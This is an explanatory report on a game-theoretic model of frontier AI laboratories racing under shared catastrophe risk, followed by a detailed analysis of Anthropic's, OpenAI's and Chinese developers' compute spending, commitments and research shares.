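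*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories whose computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Each laboratory chooses what share to use for capability research (work on stronger models). Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. The race therefore affects how the laboratories divide their computing power but not how much they have.

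It runs through a "takeoff period", which begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes out the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each laboratory keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as one of these businesses.

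A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how decisive a lead is. With Gan's value of 0.075, a laboratory that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive at the same time wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

Now suppose one laboratory considers delaying its arrival by a month. Waiting for its money, or discounting, costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff. Its poorer chance of winning the prize costs it another 2.5 per cent. In return, the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the reduction in H if all three laboratories delay by a month. One laboratory acting alone achieves only a third of that reduction, so it accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least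 2.75 per cent, or

V ≥ 8.25 per cent.

Gan divides this hurdle into 0.25 points for discounting, 0.50 for the shared hazard and 7.5 for the contest. A common rule delays every laboratory equally, so it achieves the full reduction in hazard and does not change any laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Only the discounting part of the hurdle remains, and slowing down is worthwhile as long as V exceeds 0.25 per cent. Each further month of delay removes less hazard than the one before, and the laboratories stop slowing down when V falls to their hurdle.

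| Conditions in Gan's model | Hurdle, % a month | Compute for capability research, % | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 8.25 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| They race, but each counts the full cost of its own hazard | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| A common rule sets the research share | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

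With a research share of 0.06 per cent, each laboratory still uses more compute for research than its entire original stock, because 69 months of doubling have given it almost 2,900 times as much compute as at the start. The common rule therefore assumes that somebody keeps paying for a vast expansion in chips while research uses almost none of them. In the model, the laboratories make their decisions without considering revenue from customers, who would use most of the chips.

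The table also shows why it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest and how much from laboratories ignoring harm to others, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement under a common rule. If each laboratory already accounts for all the harm it could cause, removing the contest contributes only 39 per cent of that improvement. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. The two causes multiply each other, since a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes will take three times as much risk for the same gain.

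The one other way Gan finds to reach the slow pace is for every laboratory to publish its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard its research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they release.

### What can one laboratory achieve alone?

If one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent while its two rivals stay at 50 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 61 per cent, because the rivals still produce two-thirds of the original hazard. In Gan's calculation, the rivals respond by slowing to 35 per cent, which lowers the probability to 57 per cent. The laboratory gives up most of its chance at the prize and achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring.

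Rivals may not slow down when one laboratory shows restraint. The restraint makes each rival more likely to win, which gives that rival more to lose in a catastrophe but also changes how much another month's lead is worth. When the laboratories are nearly equal, rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each laboratory's ordinary business, where N is the number of laboratories. The threshold is eight for four laboratories and three for three laboratories. Gan assumes a ratio of three with three laboratories, so a very small act of restraint produces no response. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to a safer pace.

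The difference matters for voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the American president. They agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord imposes no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speed.

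The accord could still reduce the danger. If the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, a larger reduction than one laboratory achieves by almost stopping its research. The laboratories would offset some of the benefit by racing faster, with 75 per cent of their compute in capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the probability down to 4.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate the accord's benefit, because in the model the laboratories lose nothing by taking compute from customers, whereas a real company would lose revenue. The model also does not account for whether auditors would find the problems they were looking for.

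### Where do 18 and 69 months come from?

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The 75 per cent probability of catastrophe and the number of companies come from the same scenario. He also assumed that racing laboratories devote half their compute to capability research, then set κ so that this was their best choice. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if real laboratories raced this fast, given that discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 points. It can't show that they do race this fast or that the contest drives them.

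The 69-month figure is a result, but it depends on the same scenario. The scenario includes a judgement that a safety regime would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce it, safety researchers must learn enough each month to cut the hazard at every later stage by about 8 per cent. If the researchers learned nothing by waiting, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down.

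The contest explains less of the result when the assumed danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders. If the probability starts below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes a research share of 50 per cent the laboratories' best choice. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but Gan argues that the model should use a higher figure because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

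Gan presents all these numbers as illustrations. Even the claim that the contest accounts for most of the gap holds only if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is high enough. Removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap when that probability is 25 per cent, 35 per cent when it is 15 per cent, and none of it when it is about 11.8 per cent.

### The prize, decisiveness and the division of compute

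Small errors in the inputs can greatly change the predicted behaviour. If κ is halved, Gan's three laboratories put 8 per cent of their compute into capability research instead of 50, and the takeoff lasts 29 months. If κ is doubled, they put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the takeoff lasts less than 15 months. Nobody has measured κ for AI companies. Measuring it would require data on who won and lost many comparable races with leads of different lengths, but there has been only one AI race, and it isn't over.

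The prize lies in the future too. Investors value each developer, but their valuations combine its ordinary business with its chance of coming first, and the model treats these separately. Knowing the research share wouldn't separate decisiveness from the prize either. Equally matched laboratories behave the same way whether the prize is huge and a long lead barely helps them win it, or the prize is small and a short lead nearly guarantees it. Even with perfect information about the hazard, an observer could infer only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's value.

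The division of compute is the only one of these unknowns that a developer could read from its own records. Outsiders usually see a total bill or a chip count. In Gan's model, those totals are the same at any given date whether the laboratories are racing or following a common rule.

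## How much have AI developers spent?

Anthropic spent $12.65 billion in 2025 and $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it on compute. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025. Anthropic has published its accounts, whereas OpenAI's figure comes from a financial statement that a journalist obtained.

The table below uses operating expenses, the closest measure of a developer's spending that companies regularly publish. Operating expenses include compute, salaries, marketing and stock-based pay. They exclude losses on convertible notes, which make up most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026. They include the cost of purchased chips and buildings only as depreciation, which makes little difference for developers that rent, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

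"Audited" means that an independent accounting firm has checked the figures. An American prospectus has to contain audited accounts for full years, but its figures for part of a year can be unaudited.

| Developer and period | Operating expenses ($ billion) | Of which compute ($ billion) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | – | about 2.4 | Estimated from a press report |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 12.65 | 7.33 | Audited annual accounts |
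| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 16.98 | 8.95 | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | 34.50 | 18.81 | Company filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2024 | – | about 7 | Estimated from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 34 | – | Press report of an audited statement |
| OpenAI, 2026 | – | about 50 | Projected, in court testimony |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 0.31 | 0.18 | Estimated from its listing documents |
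| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 0.31 | 0.19 | Estimated from its listing documents |

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, according to a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026 (*Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, Reuters via The Korea Times). That implies it spent about $2.4 billion in 2024. *The AI Landscape* (AI Central, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2024 revenue at $386 million, so the company spent about six dollars on compute and infrastructure that year for every dollar of revenue.

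Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October added figures for the first half of 2026. Compute cost the company $8.945 billion in those six months, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. An amendment on 2 November extended the figures to September. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives the nine-month totals, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute costs rose by $14.4 billion from the same period of 2025. Subtracting one published total from another gives most of the quarterly figures.

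| Anthropic, $ billion | Operating expenses | Compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| October to December 2025 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| January to March 2026 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 17.0 |

Anthropic's quarterly compute bill tripled between the start of 2026 and the autumn, partly because the company was paying more for each chip. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that in the third quarter it spent about $5 billion, half of its compute bill, on capacity under short-term commitments. Such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals, according to the amendment quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic had little choice, because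 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it wanted, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

The accounts don't show how large the price difference was. If short-term compute cost 50 per cent more than long-term compute, the third quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion at long-term prices instead of $9.9 billion. If Anthropic had also bought no short-term compute in the previous quarter, the amount of compute it used would have grown by about 46 per cent between the two quarters, although the expense grew by 76 per cent. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 over the same period.

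Another $2 billion of the third quarter's expenses came from a programme in which Anthropic matches its employees' donations. No cash left the company, and none of the expense was for compute. One could still count it as spending, since such a generous programme may help Anthropic recruit and keep researchers.

Anthropic's cash reserves did not fall in the same quarter, despite $17.5 billion of expenses. According to CNN Chile, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, slightly more than in June. The total it had raised from investors was still $141.1 billion, so payments from customers seem to have roughly covered the cash it spent.

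Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after a share sale that *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes as a record. As a listed American company, Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter. Its audited full-year figures for 2026 should appear early in 2027.

### OpenAI and the Chinese start-ups

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures as $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Auditors had checked the underlying statement, but OpenAI hasn't filed it publicly, so outsiders can't read the notes that would explain what each figure includes.

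In *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, Stan (2026) also relays the *Financial Times* figures and adds that OpenAI's revenue beat its target. OpenAI still spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, almost as much as Anthropic's $2.76 in the same year. Its total costs were 2.7 times Anthropic's because it was the larger company.

Close to half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That would be up to $17 billion. This figure doesn't measure OpenAI's spending on compute, because OpenAI also rents chips from other suppliers and its payments to Microsoft have included a share of its revenue.

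The figures for other years are less reliable. Estimates from press reports put OpenAI's compute spending at about $7 billion in 2024, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified in court that it would be about $50 billion in 2026. If both figures measure the same thing, that is about a sevenfold increase in two years. But Brockman's figure is a forecast, and without accounts nobody can tell whether he meant cash payments or expenses. Anthropic's compute spending grew almost eightfold between 2024 and the first nine months of 2026.

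OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American regulator in June 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. This lets the regulator examine the accounts before investors see them. OpenAI has since postponed its share sale until 2027, according to AI Central. It must publish the prospectus before it starts marketing the shares, and anyone will then be able to compare the 2025 figures with the leaked ones. As of 4 December 2026, none of the OpenAI figures in the table came from public audited accounts.

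MiniMax and Z.ai published accounts earlier than their American rivals because both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI sorted the expenses in their listing documents into compute, staff and other costs. Compute made up 57 per cent of MiniMax's spending and 62 per cent of Z.ai's, close to Anthropic's 58 per cent for 2025. But Anthropic spent about 25 times as much as MiniMax in total in the first nine months of 2025, and about 12 times as much as Z.ai on compute in the first half of that year.

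Relative to revenue, however, the Chinese companies spent more. Over the same nine months, MiniMax spent about six dollars for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic about three. Z.ai spent more than eleven dollars for each dollar of revenue.

### Capital expenditure at the large technology companies

The AI labs inside Google and Meta don't publish separate accounts, so reporters often use the parent company's capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets) instead. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion this way in 2026, according to AI Central. That is about four times Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of the year. The nearly $700 billion mentioned earlier is the combined total for the large cloud companies.

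Meta's spending on chips and data centres doesn't show how much its laboratory spends, so it can't establish that the laboratory spends four times as much as Anthropic. Suppose a company spends $140 billion on chips and data centres and spreads the cost over five years, at $28 billion a year. If its laboratory uses a quarter of the new capacity, the laboratory's share is $7 billion a year, about the same as Anthropic's compute bill for 2025. If it uses half, the share is $14 billion. An outsider who knows only the $140 billion total can't tell which share is right, and would also have to add the laboratory's share of the chips the company bought in earlier years.

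Some of the chips in these totals also go to competitors. Amazon and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, both supply Anthropic. SpaceX expects to be delivering all the capacity in its Anthropic contracts in December 2026. Anthropic will then pay it about $3.1 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware, or about $37 billion a year. Counting all of SpaceX's chip spending as SpaceXAI's would therefore wrongly include chips that Anthropic uses to train and run Claude.

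Adding up the technology companies' capital expenditure can also miss chips that other companies buy and lease to AI developers. According to AI Central, four financial firms, including Blackstone and Morgan Stanley, have organised a $63 billion company to buy AI chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Those purchases may not appear in any cloud company's or AI developer's capital expenditure, although Anthropic will record the lease.

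### How large are Anthropic's commitments?

Between September and November 2026, reporters and analysts put Anthropic's future compute spending at $518 billion, $567 billion, $637 billion, $807 billion and finally more than $900 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different things, though Anthropic was also signing new contracts throughout this period.

The $518 billion figure comes from the draft that Reuters saw in September. It covers cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations over about a decade, including the cancellable agreements with xAI. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, so the version in The Korea Times must be wrong to say that the money is for the "coming year". International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out that Anthropic left the total blank in the public prospectus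 of 26 October, though some articles attribute the $518 billion to that document.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated the total by adding $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 to between $125 billion and $150 billion of capacity for delivery from 2028 to 2031. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of agreements on 31 December 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the figures in Tom's Hardware, which show minimum purchase commitments of only about $55 billion at that date and $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. The $55 billion excludes equipment leases, which may explain some of the gap, but most of the large contracts described in the prospectus began after that date.

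The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* gives a total of about $637 billion, which is the sum of seven contracts in the prospectus: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), SpaceXAI ($120.5 billion), Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion), Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion). The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums, while those for SpaceXAI and Nscale are maximums.

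The $807 billion total includes the top estimate of $150 billion for later deliveries of Google-designed chips and about $20 billion for chips from AMD. Neither agreement commits Anthropic to a fixed sum. Tom's Hardware also used the lower estimate of $125 billion for the Google-designed chips, which gave a range of $782 billion to $807 billion. The financial news site MarketWatch published the same upper figure, according to International Business Times UK.

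Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with $895.4 billion and raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later. Almost all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The total excludes the possible payments of $150 billion to $175 billion that have no fixed amount, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* also notes. It therefore probably excludes the later Google-designed chips and the AMD agreement, which account for the difference between $637 billion and $807 billion. If so, the comparable figure is $637 billion, which Anthropic's total exceeds by about $264 billion. Most of that excess presumably comes from contracts that the October prospectus mentioned without describing and others that Anthropic signed afterwards.

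| Total ($ billion) | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | Reuters, from the September draft | Obligations over about a decade, some of which Anthropic can cancel |
| 542 to 567 | Forlini, from the October prospectus | $417 billion starting in 2026 or 2027, and an estimate for capacity from 2028 |
| about 637 | The Culled Criterion | Matches seven large contracts, some at their minimum and some at their maximum |
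| 782 to 807 | Tom's Hardware | The same seven contracts, plus estimates for later Google-designed chips and for AMD |
| 900.9 | Anthropic's amendment of 10 November | All purchase commitments and leases with fixed amounts |

Of the $895.4 billion in commitments in Anthropic's first amendment, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or rights to end the contract, and the other $681.6 billion (76 per cent) was not, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The firmest part is the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

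EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments before the end of 2030. This figure and the amount due in the first year give a rough schedule of the spending.

| Period | Commitments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
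| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 are more than three times its compute expense in the year before, which was about $21.7 billion. The commitments exclude short-term compute that Anthropic has yet to buy, and it told investors that it expected to use more short-term compute in the near term. But it could end the SpaceXAI contracts during 2027. Anthropic has had little reason so far to sign contracts for the years after 2030, so the low average for those years doesn't mean that it plans to spend less then.

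Anthropic expected to raise about $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private sale to business partners, according to Observer. Together with the cash and investments it held in September, that makes $216.5 billion, less than half of what it has committed to spend by the end of 2030. Customers or new investors will have to supply the rest, as well as the money for salaries and other expenses.

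### How accurate were the outside estimates?

Before the prospectus appeared, Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from articles in The Information, a technology news site. Those articles reported projections that Anthropic had made in December 2025 and described as optimistic. Epoch AI added the projected revenue of $4.5 billion to the projected loss of $5.2 billion to get expenses of $9.7 billion.

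Anthropic's compute spending comes to an estimated $6.8 billion. This includes a reported $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for running Claude for paying customers. The Information had reported a gross margin of 40 per cent, so the second figure is the remaining 60 per cent of revenue.

| Anthropic in 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate ($ billion) | Accounts ($ billion) | Estimate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
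| Revenue | 4.5 | 4.59 | 2% |
| Compute | 6.8 | 7.33 | 7% |
| All other expenses | 2.9 | 5.32 | 45% |
| Total expenses | 9.7 | 12.65 | 23% |

The estimate of compute was good, but the estimate of everything else was little more than half the true figure. Most of the error probably arose because The Information reported an EBITDA loss, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual writing-off of assets such as patents). Many companies also leave out pay in shares when they calculate EBITDA for investors. Epoch AI says its spending figures include this pay, but a total calculated from revenue and an EBITDA loss includes it only if the company counted it in the loss.

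Anthropic's later accounts show that the omission could be large. In the first nine months of 2026, the company reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion under standard accounting rules and an adjusted operating profit of $4.08 billion, according to CNN Chile. The adjustment therefore removed $5.34 billion, or 15 per cent, of operating expenses, including pay in shares and the charges for matching donations.

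If Anthropic had removed the same proportion in 2025, the omitted costs would have been about $2 billion, or two-thirds of the gap between the estimate and the accounts. Without the unusual $2 billion third-quarter donation charge, the proportion falls to 10 per cent and the omitted costs for 2025 fall to about $1.2 billion. Depreciation and spending above the December projections could explain the rest of the gap.

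The smaller gap in compute, about $0.5 billion, has other possible causes. Epoch AI counted compute for training and paying customers, so it may have missed compute that Anthropic used to offer Claude for free or to help its own staff. Free use can't explain much of the gap unless it grew quickly, because Tom's Hardware estimates that it cost at most $119 million in the first half of 2025. Some costs of serving customers, such as support staff, aren't compute, which would have made Epoch AI's estimate too high and the gap look smaller than it was.

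Another leak allows a similar check. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Bloomberg reported shortly before the November amendment that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent, which implies adjusted costs of about $15 billion. The amendment gave revenue of $16.96 billion and a margin of 15 per cent, which implies costs of $14.4 billion. This time the estimate based on the leak was about 4 per cent too high.

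In both cases the outsiders used numbers that originally came from Anthropic. The comparisons therefore test how well leaked figures match published accounts. They don't show how accurately someone could estimate a developer's spending by counting its chips or measuring its electricity use.

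## How much of the compute goes into research and development?

Anthropic put at least 66 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 into training, research and its own use of Claude. OpenAI put about three-quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development.

The division matters because contest theory is about what firms invest to win. A compute bill also includes the cost of serving customers, which rises with sales and is normally covered by revenue from them. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on compute, but one uses $8 billion of it for research and the other uses $3 billion. The first is investing far more in its next model, even though their total bills are the same. The division is not exact, since a developer that serves customers at a loss to win market share is also spending to compete.

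### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, using figures reported by The Information and The New York Times. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, but the last was only that year's share of a cost "amortized" over multiple years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which would mean OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute. The estimate combines this with the $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion for research and development, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research.

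The two-year period is a guess. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years instead, the same charge would represent $4 billion of research compute, and the total would be $7 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into final training runs. Companies train models some months before releasing them, so the estimate covers models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. Their final runs cost a little under $500 million, roughly a tenth of the total. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that a model generates), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

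GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI worked out its cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of renting the chips.

| GPT-4.5's final training run | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Cost if all three are at this end | $130 million | $1.19 billion |

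Epoch AI gives each input a 10 per cent chance of being below its low estimate and the same chance of being above its high estimate. Values near the middle of all three ranges give about $390 million. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but even $1.19 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

For the other models, Epoch AI started from the number of operations and converted it into money:

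cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. If H100s cost $2 an hour each and achieved 30 per cent of that top speed in practice (their utilisation), the run would have cost between $19 million and $94 million.

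The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI checked the totals against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave OpenAI about half of that revenue, which is plausible for a software company with high computing costs.

The division has probably changed since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. Epoch AI later described the company's $50 billion commitment for 2026 as roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. If both figures are right, research fell from about 74 per cent of compute spending to about 54 per cent in a year, although the amount spent on it rose by 80 per cent. The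 two figures come from different reports and may not cover the same costs.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese start-ups disclosed their spending on research compute in their listing documents, so an estimate for them does not depend on leaks. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those amounts with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs.

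| Developer and period | Research compute ($ million) | Final training runs ($ million) | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 5,000 | 480 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 32 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 27 | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu used the same conversion from FLOP to money. They assumed that utilisation was probably between 15 and 35 per cent in the main phase of training and that a chip-hour cost between $1.50 and $3. The highest cost those ranges allow is almost five times the lowest, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs and reported the middle of the results.

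The article is less consistent about reinforcement learning, the later training phase in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. The main text assumes utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this phase, but the appendix assumes 1 to 10 per cent. At the lower range, the same number of operations costs at least twice as much.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to 12.2 per cent, close to Z.ai's. That figure understates the share for the company's other models, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

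The shares for final runs also look too high for other reasons. The amount Z.ai disclosed covers only computing services bought from other companies, so it omits research on Z.ai's own machines. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for a full year that includes those months. If the nine-month figure is correct, the full-year total must be larger than theirs and the share for final runs smaller.

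These shares measure money, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Chips sit idle between experiments and while engineers fix failed jobs, whereas a final run keeps them busy. If final runs account for 10 per cent of the spending and run at 30 per cent utilisation, while everything else runs at 15 per cent, final runs perform about 18 per cent of the operations.

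Followers might spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than leaders do, because they can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. They can also train on a leading model's answers, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do this. MiniMax's higher share fits the theory but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If followers can copy most of what the leader learned from its experiments, coming first is worth less than it appears.

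### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic doesn't publish a division of its compute between research and customers, but Tom's Hardware set a limit on it using the prospectus. Of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the six months to June, up to $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers, an item that the accounts call the cost of revenue. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most another $0.64 billion. Subtracting both gives

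$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion,

or 66 per cent of the compute bill.

The remainder is a minimum because both subtracted amounts may be too large. The cost of revenue can include items other than compute, such as customer support, and free access may have cost less than estimated. If free access had cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion, or 73 per cent.

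The $5.93 billion remainder also includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, so it isn't a minimum for research alone. Some of that use has little to do with building models, such as when a company lawyer asks Claude to check a contract. Because Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool, outsiders can't separate this kind of use from research.

The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves at least $1.2 billion, or about 51 per cent. The minimum rose by 15 percentage points in a year when revenue grew 14-fold. This suggests a shift towards research but doesn't prove it, because the true share in 2025 may have been well above 51 per cent.

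Research probably cost Anthropic more than its accounts show, because they leave out the sales it gave up by running experiments on chips that could have served customers. The company says customers wanted more compute than it had. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in an average of $6.80 in revenue. An extra dollar might have brought in less, but the lost sales would still be part of the cost of staying in the race.

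Putting the estimates together shows how much the division varies.

| Developer and period | Research and development ($ billion) | Serving users ($ billion) | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 5 | 1.8 | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025, from press reports | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least 5.93, with internal use | at most 3.02 | at least 66% |
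| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 95% |

Z.ai's share was 95 per cent mostly because it had few customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares differ partly because of who pays for the compute when cloud companies sell access to their models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for this compute, while OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's $1.8 billion therefore leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. If those chips had cost $1 billion in 2024, counting them would have lowered OpenAI's research share from 74 to 64 per cent.

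These shares also go out of date quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI is growing threefold a year, so a breakdown from a year ago describes a much smaller company.

### When inference is research

A good deal of research consists of running trained models, which is inference, although the table lists research and inference separately. Developers use one model to write training data for another. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an answer before the training software can score it, so inference makes up much of that training.

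Researchers also use models as assistants, including coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The median had risen by 62 per cent since September, and a tenth of the researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day. At the median rate, 1,000 researchers would use $600 million worth in a year of 250 working days. The cost to OpenAI would be lower, since list prices normally include a profit.

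In a survey, the same researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their agents for three months. They evidently regard agents as a substitute for other research compute. A developer that counted every use of a finished model as inference would therefore understate its research compute, and the error would grow as agents did more of the work. Meters designed to distinguish research from inference by how the chips behave face the same problem, because agents doing research also run inference.

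### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and stated that training it had cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the chip-hours of the final training run, about 2.8 million, by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators took it as the cost of developing the model and compared it with the far larger budgets of American companies.

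Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what those experiments cost. If final runs made up the same share of its research compute as at the three companies above, the research behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. That would be four to ten times the figure reported in headlines, though still cheap by American standards.

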